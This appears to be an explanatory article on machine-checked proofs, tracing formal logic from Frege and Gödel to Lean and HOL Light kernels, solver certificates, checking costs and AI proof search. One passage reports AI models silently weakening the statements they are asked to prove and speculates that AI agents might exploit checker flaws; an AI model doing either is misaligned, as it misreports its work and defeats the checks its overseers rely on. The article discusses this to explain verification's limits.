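# Formal verification of AI-written proofs and programs: what can be derived from explicit logical rules and what cannot

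## Proofs, formal systems and what a machine can check

Formal verification uses machine-checkable proofs to establish that a mathematical statement is true, or that a program meets its specification (an exact statement of its required behavior). For about fifty years people wrote these proofs slowly, by hand, in proof assistants, which are programs that check the definitions, statements and proofs a user writes. AI systems now write such proofs too. In September 2026 OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and formalized the result in Lean, the proof assistant used for most AI-written proofs. Anthropic had formalized all of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean the week before, which "hardly caused a stir", according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026).

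Few people will read proofs like these line by line, so the main reason to believe them is that a program has checked them. How much that check justifies belief depends on what a proof is in the strict sense.

### Axioms, rules and derivations

A formal system consists of a precise language, axioms and inference rules. An axiom is a sentence that anyone may write down without justification. An inference rule lets one write a new sentence when earlier sentences have certain forms. A derivation is a sequence or tree of sentences, each of which is an axiom, an assumption or the result of applying a rule to earlier sentences. A theorem is the last sentence of a derivation that has no open assumptions.

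The definition of a formal system in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* also requires a mechanical procedure that can decide whether a given sentence is an axiom and whether a given step correctly applies a rule. A system can meet this requirement even if it has infinitely many axioms. Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the whole numbers, has a separate induction axiom for every formula φ: if φ holds of 0, and holds of n + 1 whenever it holds of n, then it holds of every number. Nobody could list all of these axioms, but a program can tell whether a given sentence has that form. So a program can also decide whether any finite text is a derivation by checking each line.

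Here is a complete derivation, in the style called natural deduction, which Gerhard Gentzen designed in the 1930s. Each logical word has rules for introducing it and rules for eliminating it. For "and", written ∧, the elimination rule permits a step from A ∧ B to A, and equally to B. The introduction rule permits a step from two separate sentences to their conjunction. Franke, in *Natural deduction for propositional logic*, gets from "A and B" to "B and A" in four lines:

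| Line | Formula | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ∧ B | assumption |
| 2 | A | ∧-elimination, line 1 |
| 3 | B | ∧-elimination, line 1 |
| 4 | B ∧ A | ∧-introduction, lines 3 and 2 |

The Lean community's *Natural Deduction for Propositional Logic*, a textbook chapter, gives the same argument in everyday words, with "Susan is tall" for A and "John is happy" for B. Anyone who grants the two together may infer each separately, then join them in the opposite order. To check line 4, a program needs no information about Susan. It only compares symbols, confirming that line 4 is B from line 3, followed by ∧ and A from line 2. If line 1 were "A or B" and the next line were B, no rule would fit, and the program would reject the proof at that line. Since B ∧ A follows from the assumption A ∧ B, one more rule, implication-introduction, permits the line (A ∧ B) → (B ∧ A), a theorem that rests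 on no assumptions.

Because the rules depend only on the shapes of sentences, someone has to show separately that they lead from truths to truths. Franke calls an argument valid when every assignment of true and false that makes the premises true also makes the conclusion true. Of the four possible assignments to A and B, only the one that makes both true makes A ∧ B true. It also makes B ∧ A true, so the argument from A ∧ B to B ∧ A is valid. A system is *sound* if everything derivable in it is valid, and logicians can usually prove this by examining the rules one at a time. It is *complete* if everything valid is derivable, which is usually much harder to prove. Kurt Gödel proved completeness in 1929 for first-order logic, which adds "all" and "some" to "and", "or", "not" and "if".

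A system is *consistent* if it never derives both a sentence and its negation. In standard logic, any sentence can be derived from a contradiction, so an inconsistent system derives every sentence. A checker for such a system could still confirm that each line of a proof follows the rules, but this would be no evidence that the conclusion is true.

### From Frege to Hilbert

Gottlob Frege, a mathematician at Jena, wanted to know how much of arithmetic he could derive from logic alone, but he found that he couldn't keep his reasoning free of gaps in ordinary German. In his 1879 booklet *Begriffsschrift*, he introduced an artificial notation meant to "point out every presupposition that tries to sneak in unnoticed". He compared the notation to a microscope and ordinary language to the eye. A microscope is useless for most of what eyes do, but it works better when a task demands sharp resolution.

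Frege's notation protected against errors in the steps of a proof, but not against a bad axiom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gottlob Frege* recounts that Bertrand Russell wrote to Frege on June 16, 1902, about a contradiction in Frege's later system, published in 1893. Russell's example was the class of all classes that are not members of themselves, which is a member of itself if and only if it is not. Frege tried to repair the axiom responsible but failed.

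Alfred North Whitehead and Russell tried again in *Principia Mathematica*, published in three volumes in 1910, 1912 and 1913. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the book describes it as a defense of the thesis that mathematics in some sense reduces to logic. The book became notorious for reaching 1 + 1 = 2 only after some 360 pages, but it also showed how much mathematics one could derive in a formal system. David Hilbert then proposed to settle the question of foundations for good. As Zach summarizes it in *Hilbert's Program Then and Now*, the 1921 program was to put classical mathematics into axiomatic systems and then prove those systems consistent by restricted, "finitary" means that no one would dispute. Hilbert also wanted a decision procedure, a mechanical method for determining whether any given statement was provable.

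### What Gödel and Turing ruled out

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem (1931) uses "complete" in a second sense. A system is complete in this sense if, for every sentence of its language, it proves either the sentence or its negation. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system in which one can do a certain amount of arithmetic has a sentence in its language that can be neither proved nor refuted in the system.

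Gödel's method produces such a sentence. A mechanical test decides what counts as a derivation in F, so arithmetic can express that test as a relation between numbers. Gödel used this to build a sentence G that is true exactly when F has no derivation of G. If F did derive G, then F could verify the derivation, and so derive not-G as well, and F would be inconsistent. A consistent F therefore has no derivation of G, which makes G true. (Excluding a derivation of not-G takes a little more: either an assumption stronger than consistency, or an improvement that J. Barkley Rosser found in 1936.)

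By the second theorem, a consistent F of this sort cannot prove its own consistency, so adding the false axiom "F is inconsistent" to F yields a system that is still consistent. Consistency alone is therefore a weak guarantee, because a consistent system can derive falsehoods.

Gödel's two incompleteness theorems concern derivability in one given system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore calls it a misunderstanding to conclude, as people often do, that there are truths nobody can prove. Any sentence that F leaves open is derivable in some other system, if only in one that takes it as an axiom, though such a derivation won't persuade anyone who doubts the sentence. The usual axioms of set theory (ZFC) are more than enough for all ordinary mathematics, so a mathematician with a correct proof by ordinary methods can expect a derivation to exist. Even so, Paulson (2025), in *50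 years of proof assistants*, recalls logicians who thought formalized mathematics impossible, "somehow fixating on Gödel's incompleteness". Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, later used it to formalize the second incompleteness theorem.

Five years after Gödel's result, *On computable numbers, with an application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (Turing, 1936) showed that the decision procedure Hilbert hoped for cannot exist. Turing showed how to write, for any computing machine M, a logical formula that is provable exactly when M ever prints a 0. A general method for deciding provability would therefore decide whether any given machine ever prints a 0. No method can do that, because one could build a machine that applies the method to its own description and then does the opposite of the method's answer. Alonzo Church reached the same conclusion independently.

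Checking a proof is a different problem from finding one. In *Gödel's Proof*, Suber warns against confusing a test for being a proof, which every well-made system has, with a test for being a theorem, which reasonably strong systems usually lack. To find out whether a formula U is provable, a machine can generate every possible text in order of length, check each, and stop at the first derivation of U. If a derivation exists, the machine will eventually reach it. Otherwise it runs forever, and an observer can never conclude that U is unprovable just because the machine hasn't stopped yet.

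In practice, blind search fails long before that. With fifty symbols to choose from, there are about 10^170 texts of a hundred characters, and the proofs of interest run to thousands of lines. Skill at proving, in people or in AI systems, is largely skill at guessing which few candidates to try. Despite the limits, proving can be fully automated in some theories. The theory of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication is both complete and decidable, and so is the elementary theory of the real numbers with both operations. Turing noted that completeness would help decide a formula U, because listing the provable formulas one after another must eventually produce either U or its negation.

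### The first proof checkers

Programmable computers made it possible to build the mechanical test. In 1961, John McCarthy argued that computers should check mathematical proofs and proofs that programs meet their specifications. Harrison, Urban and Wiedijk's *History of Interactive Theorem Proving* traces today's proof assistants largely to two systems that came soon after.

Nicolaas de Bruijn, a Dutch mathematician, developed the formal language Automath at Eindhoven in 1967 and 1968. He was partly inspired by a very complicated proof that he had once checked by hand, writing all the steps on one large sheet of paper. In Automath, a proof is an object, and each object has a type, a label for the kind of thing it is. An object of type "proof of A" exists only if A follows from the axioms, so checking a proof means checking that an expression has the right type. L. S. van Benthem Jutting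 translated all of Edmund Landau's *Grundlagen*, a textbook on the construction of the number system, into a version of Automath.

Robin Milner's first system, Stanford LCF, dates from 1971–72 and had two defects: stored proofs filled the computer's memory, and users could not add their own proof commands. In its successor, Edinburgh LCF, Milner made "theorem" a protected data type in ML, a programming language he and his colleagues invented for the system. Each inference rule became a function. The function for modus ponens, for example, takes the theorems "if p then q" and "p" and returns the theorem "q". Only the primitive rules can create a value of the type "theorem". Users can write elaborate search programs using these rules, and a bug may make a program fail or prove a different theorem from the intended one, but it cannot make the program produce a false theorem. The system also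 did not have to store the proof. Mike Gordon, who worked on it, compared this to a lecturer wiping early steps off the blackboard to make room for later ones.

Both designs confine trust to a small piece of code, which people now call the kernel.

### An unreliable author and a reliable result

Milner's design protected users from their own buggy programs, and it works just as well for AI-written proofs. Whether a checker accepts a proof doesn't depend on the author's reputation or how confident the prose sounds, which matters because language models write wrong arguments as fluently as right ones. A system that produced ninety-nine bad proofs for every good one would still be useful, because the checker would reject the bad ones.

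In *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), a compiler developer reports that the AI agent Claude Code took about four days to write some 7,800 lines of proof, in the proof assistant Rocq, that one stage of a compiler is correct. A comparable proof had earlier taken the developer several months. The agent wrote a piece, ran the checker, read the error and tried again, sometimes overnight and unsupervised. The developer gave hints in plain language when it got stuck, but wrote none of the proof. "The LLM is not trusted," the developer writes, but the user must still trust the specification and the checker.

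That is a large reduction, but the statement and the checker both still need care. The same developer warns that models sometimes silently weaken the statement they are supposed to prove, and the checker then correctly accepts a proof of the wrong statement. A random error in a proof is very unlikely to exploit a flaw in the checker's kernel, but the errors of an AI system under pressure to get a proof accepted are not random. One commenter on the Computational Complexity post thought an unsupervised swarm of AI agents might find and exploit such a flaw. Another thought a wrongly encoded problem statement was a more likely problem. A rejected proof is also only weak evidence against the theorem, since a true statement can have any number of failed proofs.

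### Three kinds of claim

Frege divided the truths that need justification into those that logic alone can prove and those whose proof needs "facts of experience". Machine checking reveals a third kind, which concerns how a sentence in ordinary language should be expressed in a formal one. Someone has to decide this before a machine can check anything.

"John is happy and Susan is tall" follows from "Susan is tall and John is happy" by the rules for "and", and a machine can check this conclusively. Whether John is in fact happy depends on the world, so someone has to find out by observing him. A derivation can assume "John is happy" and correctly derive conclusions from it, but checking the derivation shows only that the conclusions follow from the assumption.

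The third kind depends on what someone meant. *The Logic Notes*, a set of teaching notes, gives the example "Joe found he had no friends and became a logician." Swapping the halves changes the story, because Joe then becomes a logician before he finds he has no friends. The four-line derivation above permits the swap and contains no error. The mistake is translating "and" as ∧, which doesn't express order, when the sentence meant "and then". Checking the symbols can't reveal this mistake, because they don't record the intended meaning.

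Most claims that matter in practice combine the three. "This program sorts the customer list correctly" includes a mathematical part (for every input, the output has the same entries in ascending order), a question about intent (whether "Öberg" should go after "Oberg" or after "Zimmer") and a factual part (the computer carries out its instructions as its manual describes).

### From the claim to the logic

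The grounds for believing a machine-checked theorem depend on its formal statement, the derivation, the checker and the underlying logic. The informal claim of Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. The formal statement is a sentence in Lean's language that is supposed to express this, together with the definitions it depends on, such as those of number and power. If the formal statement mistakenly required n to be both greater than 2 and less than 2, it would have a one-line proof that did not establish the theorem. The derivation may be enormous, but nobody needs to read it because the checker does the checking. The checker is a program that people wrote, and it can have bugs. It enforces the axioms and rules of a logic, which can also be faulty, as Frege's was. By the second incompleteness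 theorem, a consistent logic of this strength cannot prove its own consistency.

Software verification starts in the same way, with a specification in place of the theorem. But a proof about source code applies to a running machine only if the compiler translates the code into instructions correctly and the processor executes them correctly. If the program controls a pump or an aircraft, the claim people care about also involves water pressure or airflow.

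## How a proof is reduced to primitive logical rules

Authors of Lean proofs leave out most of the steps, much as mathematicians do on paper. Lean fills in the gaps and passes the finished derivation to its kernel. The theorem that "p and q" implies "q and p", which took four lines to derive above, is short enough to follow all the way through. An author might write it like this:

```
theorem and_swap (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p := by
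  intro h
  constructor
  · exact h.right
  · exact h.left
```

The first line names the theorem and states it for any two propositions p and q. The lines after `by` are tactics, commands that build the proof.

### From source text to proof term

Lean first parses the text into a tree. It expands notation, so that `p ∧ q` becomes `And p q`. It then translates the convenient language people write into a much simpler core language, a step called elaboration. The Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation* attributes the kernel's small size to the simplicity of the core language. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who want to write their own kernel, lists only ten kinds of expression.

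The elaborator also runs the tactics. Each one takes an unfinished proof with holes in it and fills a hole, sometimes leaving smaller holes behind:

| After | Proof so far | Still to prove |
|---|---|---|
| the start | ?1 | p ∧ q → q ∧ p |
| `intro h` | fun h => ?2 | q ∧ p |
| `constructor` | fun h => And.intro ?3 ?4 | q, and p |
| `exact h.right` | fun h => And.intro h.right ?4 | p |
| `exact h.left` | fun h => And.intro h.right h.left | nothing |

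Once the elaborator has filled in everything the author left implicit, the result is this:

```
fun (p : Prop) (q : Prop) (h : And p q) =>
  And.intro q p (And.right p q h) (And.left p q h)
```

A proof term is the complete derivation written out as a data object. In their MIT lecture notes *Lean*, Freer and Subramanian (2026) prove the same fact in three styles, with and without tactics, and all three produce the same term. The kernel receives only this term, not the tactics.

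A finished proof needs a separate check, even though it would be simpler to call the theorem proved when no holes remain. Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, which documents a small teaching prover, describes what happened when a sibling program lacked this check. Four defects in its interactive proof builder combined to report a finished proof of Peirce's law, ((p → q) → p) → p, which the program's rules could not prove. The fix was to check every finished proof separately against the statement the user originally entered.

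### Propositions as types

Lean's kernel is a type checker. In ordinary programming, a type checker confirms that a function expecting a number never gets a piece of text. Lean applies type checking to logic by treating each proposition as a type and each proof of it as a term of that type. The notation `h : p` can be read as "h is a proof of p". The proposition 2 + 2 = 5 is a valid type, but it has no terms.

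On this reading, a proof of "p implies q" is a function that turns any proof of p into a proof of q. A proof of "p and q" is a pair with a proof of p on the left and a proof of q on the right. A proof of "for every number n, n + 0 = n" is also a function, which returns a proof of 7 + 0 = 7 when given 7. Because the type of its output depends on the input, logicians call the function's type a dependent function type and write it (x : A) → B, where B may mention x.

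Most steps in a proof use one of the four rules in the table. *Translating Proofs from Lean to Dedukti* (Vaishnav, 2026) gives the full list, which includes rules for universes, local definitions and fields of structures. Γ is the context, the list of variables and assumptions in force, and Γ ⊢ t : A means that t has type A in that context. The table leaves out side conditions requiring A and B to be proper types.

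| Rule | From | Infer | In words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variable | Γ contains x : A | Γ ⊢ x : A | One may use an assumption. |
| Function | Γ, x : A ⊢ e : B | Γ ⊢ (fun (x : A) => e) : (x : A) → B | If e proves B from an assumed proof x of A, the function proves "A implies B". |
| Application | Γ ⊢ f : (x : A) → B and Γ ⊢ a : A | Γ ⊢ f a : B[a/x] | A proof of "A implies B", applied to a proof of A, proves B. |
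| Conversion | Γ ⊢ t : A and Γ ⊢ A ≡ B | Γ ⊢ t : B | A proof of A also proves B if A and B are equal by computation. |

B[a/x] is B with a substituted for x. When A is a type of objects such as numbers, the function and application rules govern "for every" instead of "implies".

To check the term for `and_swap`, the kernel works from the inside out. The context contains h : p ∧ q, so h has type p ∧ q by the variable rule. The library declares that `And.right` takes two propositions a and b and a proof of a ∧ b, and returns a proof of b. Three uses of the application rule therefore give `And.right p q h` the type q. In the same way, `And.left p q h` has type p. `And.intro q p` takes a proof of q and then a proof of p, so applying it to these two terms gives the whole body the type q ∧ p. The function rule, used three times, removes h, q and p from the context and leaves a term of type p ∧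 q → q ∧ p for all p and q. Finally, the kernel compares this type with the one stated in the theorem and accepts the proof because they match.

The two elimination steps in the earlier Gentzen derivation correspond to `And.left` and `And.right`, the introduction step to `And.intro`, and implication-introduction to the function rule. If an author swapped the two halves and wrote `And.intro h.left h.right`, the kernel would reject the term because `h.left` proves p where a proof of q is required.

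Substitution can turn a false formula into a true one if variable names clash. Over the whole numbers, the formula "for every y, x = y" is false whatever x is. Substituting a variable named y for x gives "for every y, y = y", which is true. To prevent this, kernels commonly replace names with de Bruijn indices, which count the binders (a "for every" or a "fun") between a variable and the binder that introduced it. Peano Lab points out that the program must still shift these indices correctly whenever it moves an expression under another binder.

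Types have types as well. Propositions belong to a type called `Prop`, `Prop` belongs to `Type`, `Type` belongs to `Type 1`, and so on without end. This hierarchy prevents any type from containing itself. If one did, we could derive Girard's paradox, a version of the contradiction Russell found in Frege's system.

### Inductive types and why 2 + 2 = 4

The natural numbers are not built into the rules above. Lean's library defines them as an inductive type, by listing the ways to construct one:

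```
inductive Nat where
  | zero : Nat
  | succ (n : Nat) : Nat
```

A number is either zero or the successor of another number, so 2 is `succ (succ zero)`. From this declaration Lean generates a recursor, `Nat.rec`, which defines functions on numbers by saying what to do in each case. Given a value z for zero and a step function s, it computes by two rules:

```
Nat.rec z s zero      ⇝  z
Nat.rec z s (succ n)  ⇝  s n (Nat.rec z s n)
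```

The recursor also supplies proof by induction. If z is a proof that some property holds of 0, and s turns a proof for n into a proof for n + 1, then `Nat.rec z s` is a function that takes any natural number and returns a proof that the property holds of it. Peano arithmetic needs a separate induction axiom for every formula, but `Nat.rec` is a single constant that takes the property as an argument.

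Vaishnav defines addition with the recursor as n + m = `Nat.rec n (fun _ r => succ r) m`, which means "start from n and take the successor m times". The sum 2 + 2 then unfolds like this:

```
2 + 2
  ⇝  Nat.rec 2 (fun _ r => succ r) (succ 1)     unfold the definition of +
  ⇝  (fun _ r => succ r) 1 (2 + 1)              recursor rule for succ
  ⇝  succ (2 + 1)                               put the arguments into the function
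  ⇝  succ (succ (2 + 0))                        the same again
  ⇝  succ (succ 2)                              recursor rule for zero
```

The last line is 4. (Lean's actual + goes through a few more definitions, which unfold the same way.) Two expressions are *definitionally equal*, written ≡, if the kernel can reduce them to the same expression by such steps. The only primitive way to prove an equation is `Eq.refl a`, which proves a = a, so `Eq.refl 4` proves 4 = 4. Since 2 + 2 ≡ 4, the propositions 2 + 2 = 4 and 4 = 4 are also definitionally equal, and the conversion rule lets `Eq.refl 4` prove both.

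Computation alone proves only some equations. With this definition, n + 0 ≡ n holds for a variable n, because the recursor acts on the second number, which is zero. But 0 + n does not reduce further, because the variable n is not written as either zero or a successor. An author has to use induction to prove 0 + n = n.

Large calculations would be impractically slow if the kernel counted in successors, so it does arithmetic on numerals with GMP, a standard library for large integers. Mario Carneiro, who wrote the first formal description of Lean's type theory, confirmed the use of GMP in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025), the record of the Lean community's discussions. This makes 3 + 4 = 7 quick to check, but it adds GMP to the trusted base, which is everything that must be right for a passed check to mean what people think it means.

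The kernel also treats any two proofs of the same proposition as definitionally equal, a principle called proof irrelevance. Suppose one defines "a number less than 5" as a number packaged with a proof that it is less than 5. Then 3 packaged with one proof equals 3 packaged with another, as mathematicians would expect.

Checking a derivation that uses conversion takes more than following a list of steps, because the proof term doesn't record the steps of a computation and the kernel has to find them. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) notes that Lean's type checker can't be complete, because of undecidability results about Lean's type theory. The checker can accept a ≡ b and b ≡ c yet fail to find a ≡ c, and someone can construct a term on which it never finishes. The Lean Language Reference calls failures of the first kind "exceedingly rare" and says the second is known only in code written to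 provoke it. Either problem can keep the kernel from accepting a valid proof, but neither makes it accept an invalid one.

A careless inductive definition could make the logic inconsistent. Suppose someone declared a type `Bad` whose one constructor takes a function from `Bad` to `False`, the proposition with no proofs. Given any member of `Bad`, one could extract its function and apply it to the member itself, which yields a proof of `False`. This argument is itself a function from `Bad` to `False`, so the constructor turns it into a member of `Bad`. Applying the function to that member then proves `False`. To prevent this, the kernel rejects any constructor that takes a function whose input is the new type.

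Unrestricted recursive definitions would also be unsafe, because a proof defined as itself could prove any statement. The elaborator must therefore translate every recursive definition used in a proof into recursors, which always terminate, before the kernel accepts it.

### Three axioms

Almost all of Lean's mathematics rests on these rules plus three axioms, which Lean's reference manual states as follows (slightly abbreviated):

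```
propext           : (a ↔ b) → a = b
Quot.sound        : r a b → Quot.mk r a = Quot.mk r b
Classical.choice  : Nonempty α → α
```

Propositional extensionality, `propext`, makes two propositions equal when each implies the other. An author who has proved that "n is even" and "n² is even" are equivalent can then replace one with the other inside any larger expression.

The axiom `Quot.sound` concerns quotients, which treat different objects as the same. Freer and Subramanian give the example of representing an integer a − b by a pair of natural numbers (a, b), and relating (a, b) to (c, d) when a + d = b + c. The pairs (2, 5) and (0, 3) are related because both represent −3. The axiom lets one conclude that related pairs give equal members of the quotient. Lean itself defines the integers without a quotient, but Mathlib, the large, human-reviewed mathematics library shared by Lean users,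 uses one to build the real numbers from sequences of rationals. One can also use the axiom to prove that two functions are equal if they agree on every input.

Lean's axiom `Classical.choice` gives an element of any nonempty type, without specifying which one. For example, an author who knows that an equation has a solution may write "let x be a solution" and continue. Imperial College London's teaching page *The axiom of choice* notes that the axiom chooses an element of every nonempty type at once, so it easily implies the usual axiom of choice in set theory. Together with Lean's other two standard axioms, it also implies the law of excluded middle, that every proposition is true or false.

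A drawback of using an axiom is that computation stops there. The kernel has no rule that determines which element `Classical.choice` picks, so a number defined with it may never reduce to a numeral. Theorem Proving in Lean 4's *Axioms and Computation* warns of such consequences, which are separate from whether an axiom is correct. This matters little to most mathematicians, who want to prove things about the number rather than compute it.

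The kernel checks that an axiom is well formed, but not that it is true, so an author could declare `axiom oops : False` and prove anything. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom on which a theorem depends, directly or indirectly. If the list contains anything beyond the standard three, the theorem is only as reliable as the extra assumption. Carneiro proved in an earlier thesis that the logic of Lean 3, including those three axioms, is consistent if ZFC remains consistent with any finite number of inaccessible cardinals added. Inaccessible cardinals are infinite sets so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist.

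### Theorems as protected values

Lean meets the de Bruijn criterion. As Adam Chlipala puts it in a textbook quoted in *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a proof assistant satisfies this criterion when it produces proof terms in a small kernel language, even if it finds them through a complicated search. A reader can then ignore bugs in the search and rely on the kernel to believe the theorem.

Milner's LCF design achieves the same separation without proof terms. HOL Light is the leanest well-known example. John Harrison wrote it in the 1990s, and it runs in OCaml, a descendant of ML. Its theorems are values of a protected type, each holding a set of assumptions and a conclusion, and ten kernel functions derive new theorems. In the table, Γ and Δ are sets of assumptions, and λx. t is the function that takes x to t.

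| HOL Light rule | From | Infer |
|---|---|---|
| REFL | a term t | ⊢ t = t |
| TRANS | Γ ⊢ s = t and Δ ⊢ t = u | Γ ∪ Δ ⊢ s = u |
| MK_COMB | Γ ⊢ f = g and Δ ⊢ s = t | Γ ∪ Δ ⊢ f s = g t |
| ABS | Γ ⊢ s = t, with x not free in Γ | Γ ⊢ (λx. s) = (λx. t) |
| BETA | a term (λx. t) x | ⊢ (λx. t) x = t |
| ASSUME | a proposition p | p ⊢ p |
| EQ_MP | Γ ⊢ p = q and Δ ⊢ p | Γ ∪ Δ ⊢ q |
| DEDUCT_ANTISYM_RULE | Γ ⊢ p and Δ ⊢ q | (Γ − {q}) ∪ (Δ − {p}) ⊢ p = q |
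| INST | a theorem | the same theorem with terms put in for its free variables |
| INST_TYPE | a theorem | the same theorem with types put in for its type variables |

Nearly everything here is about equality, and "and" doesn't appear at all. HOL Light defines p ∧ q as the equation (λf. f p q) = (λf. f T T), where T is a true proposition. To get p out of p ∧ q, one applies both sides of that equation to the function that returns the first of its two arguments (MK_COMB). Computing both sides (BETA) leaves p = T, and since T holds, so does p (EQ_MP). An ordinary OCaml function called CONJUNCT1 packages these steps. With it and similar functions, the swap theorem becomes:

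```
let th = ASSUME `p /\ q` in
DISCH `p /\ q` (CONJ (CONJUNCT2 th) (CONJUNCT1 th))
```

This program has almost the same structure as the Lean proof term, but it produces the theorem by running. CONJ joins the two halves, DISCH turns the assumption into an implication, and the output is ⊢ p ∧ q ⇒ q ∧ p.

HOL Light also has three axioms: λx. t x equals t; if anything has a property P, then a chosen object εP has it; and some function from a basic type to itself is one-to-one but doesn't reach every element, which makes that type infinite. Lean needs no axiom of infinity because its inductive types already supply the natural numbers. Whether a principle is an axiom or a rule is partly a design choice. Lean uses the axiom `propext` to make propositions equal when each follows from the other, while HOL Light uses the rule DEDUCT_ANTISYM_RULE.

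Under the LCF design, HOL Light and Milner's system save memory by not storing their proofs. Lean keeps its proof terms, and the export of all of Mathlib takes up 5.9 gigabytes, according to Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"*. Lean's kernel rarely has to inspect a stored proof again because, under proof irrelevance, later theorems don't depend on the proof's contents. Lean keeps the terms mainly so that others can recheck them.

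The main advantage of keeping proof terms is that an independent checker, a separately written program, can recheck exported terms without using any part of Lean. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public benchmark for such checkers, had 36 entries in the round under way at the end of November 2026. Some were variants of each other, and the languages used included Rust, Haskell, C#, COBOL and TeX. Twenty-five of the entries checked and accepted the whole of Mathlib. HOL Light normally keeps no proof terms, so rechecking a theorem normally means rerunning the program that made it, on the same kernel. Developers have also modified kernels of this kind to record each primitive step for another program to replay, but these records take up large files, as proof terms do.

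HOL Light's kernel is a few hundred lines of OCaml, while Freer and Subramanian put Lean's at about 8,000 lines of C++. Lean's kernel has to infer types, search for definitional equalities, check inductive declarations and calculate with numerals. HOL Light leaves all of this to code outside its kernel, and that code must justify each step by the ten rules. A bigger kernel can contain more faults, and Paulson has criticized large kernels for this reason. But the LCF guarantee also depends on the programming language to protect the theorem type, while a proof term needs no such protection. Using proof terms doesn't by itself require a big kernel, since Peano Lab uses them and its checker for arithmetic is 234 lines long.

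### When a solver's verdict replaces the derivation

Many tools for verifying programs produce neither a proof term nor a protected theorem. Dafny, Verus (for programs in Rust) and F* send most of their proof obligations, called verification conditions, to an SMT solver, a program that decides automatically whether some assignment of values can satisfy a logical formula. To prove a formula, the solver checks whether its negation can be satisfied. For the swap theorem, it would search for values that make p ∧ q true and q ∧ p false. If the solver returns "unsatisfiable", no counterexample exists and the tool reports success.

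People accept this arrangement because the programmer often writes no proof at all. But the solver returns only a one-word answer. All three tools ordinarily use Z3, a solver with hundreds of thousands of lines of code, and a bug that leads it to answer "unsatisfiable" wrongly can make a false claim pass. The code that translates programs into formulas must also be trusted. F* also lets users write proofs with tactics and explicit terms, but a proof that ends in a call to the solver still depends on the solver.

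One remedy is to have the solver output a certificate, which is a record of the inferences behind its answer. For the swap theorem, the solver must try to satisfy p, q, and "not q or not p" at once. From q and the third condition it can infer "not p", which contradicts p. Those two inferences are a complete certificate of unsatisfiability, and a simple program can check them, so the solver doesn't have to be trusted. Solvers such as cvc5 and veriT can print certificates for richer theories, and Isabelle can replay some of them through its own kernel. The certificates may be very long, and the solver's developers have to write a justification for every shortcut the solver uses.

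Another compromise is for the kernel to accept the result of a calculation. A claim is decidable if a program can compute whether it is true. Lean's `decide` tactic runs such a program by unfolding definitions, as it would to evaluate 2 + 2, and the kernel repeats the unfolding. This can be far too slow for a large search. With the option `+native`, Lean instead compiles the program so that it runs faster, and accepts the answer as an axiom.

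The trusted base then includes Lean's compiler and every place where a library substitutes fast code for a definition. If the code and the definition ever disagree, someone can use the disagreement to prove a falsehood. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that external checkers can't check such proofs, since they have no access to the compiler. Up to version 4.28, Lean recorded this reliance as a single axiom, `Lean.trustCompiler`. Since version 4.29 it adds a separate axiom for each computation, so a reader can see which results the theorem assumes. Mathlib doesn't permit such proofs, as Kim Morrison noted in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025).

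Lean's `bv_decide` tactic, which proves claims about fixed-width computer integers, combines the two methods. An outside solver finds the answer and produces a certificate, which a checker proved correct in Lean then verifies. Lean runs the checker as compiled code, so users must trust the compiler, but not the solver.

### What the reduction costs

Checking a proof takes little computation compared with almost everything else. Lean's official kernel needs 33.7 minutes and 9.9 gigabytes of memory to check all of Mathlib, while nano-lean, the fastest program in the Lean Kernel Arena, needs 63 seconds and 5 gigabytes. The Arena counts processor instructions and converts them to time at a fixed rate, so the times don't depend on the machine. A 1.5-gigabyte export labelled "navier-stokes-euler" takes the official kernel 11.2 minutes.

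Much of the variation comes from the order in which a checker unfolds definitions. A kernel that compares two expressions at the right moment can often confirm that they match without computing either, but one that unfolds them too early may do an enormous, unnecessary calculation. One of the Arena's performance tests takes the official kernel 14 seconds and nano-lean about a millisecond. This also affects proof authors, because a proof that relies on one kernel's unfolding order may be impractically slow to check on another.

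The full derivations are long. Mathlib's export has 112.1 million lines, nearly 300 for every theorem and definition that Freer and Subramanian counted in March 2026. The elaborator generates these lines from a much shorter source text, which is still longer than a proof on paper. Around 2000, Freek Wiedijk, a computer scientist at Nijmegen, measured the ratio of source text to paper proof for three formalizations and got about four each time. He compared compressed files to discount wordiness, and named the ratio the de Bruijn factor.

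The factor measures only length, and formalizing a proof can take much more work than it suggests. A paper proof may cite a standard result in half a line. If Mathlib lacks that result, someone has to formalize it first, along with whatever it depends on. Freer and Subramanian report that a missing prerequisite can take more work than the target theorem, and that much of the effort in frontier projects goes into extending the library.

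## How AI-written proofs are produced and audited

AI systems use a proof checker such as Lean while they are still searching for a proof. A model writes a candidate, Lean accepts it or returns an error, and the model tries again. Developers also train models on these results, making the kinds of attempt that Lean accepted more likely. The thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes the checker as turning noisy model output into a training signal. Nobody has to grade the attempts by hand, so developers can run the loop millions of times.

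### AlphaProof

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how this loop works in AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system modeled on the game-playing program AlphaZero. A list of the current assumptions and open goals takes the place of a board position, and a tactic takes the place of a move. Lean executes the tactic and returns the new list.

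AlphaProof loses one point for every tactic it applies, which favors short proofs. When a tactic splits a goal into several, only the branch with the worst total counts. If G is the total from a given state to the end of the proof, then:

```
after an ordinary tactic:       G(state) = −1 + G(next state)
after a tactic that splits it:  G(state) = −1 + min(G(goal 1), G(goal 2), ...)
```

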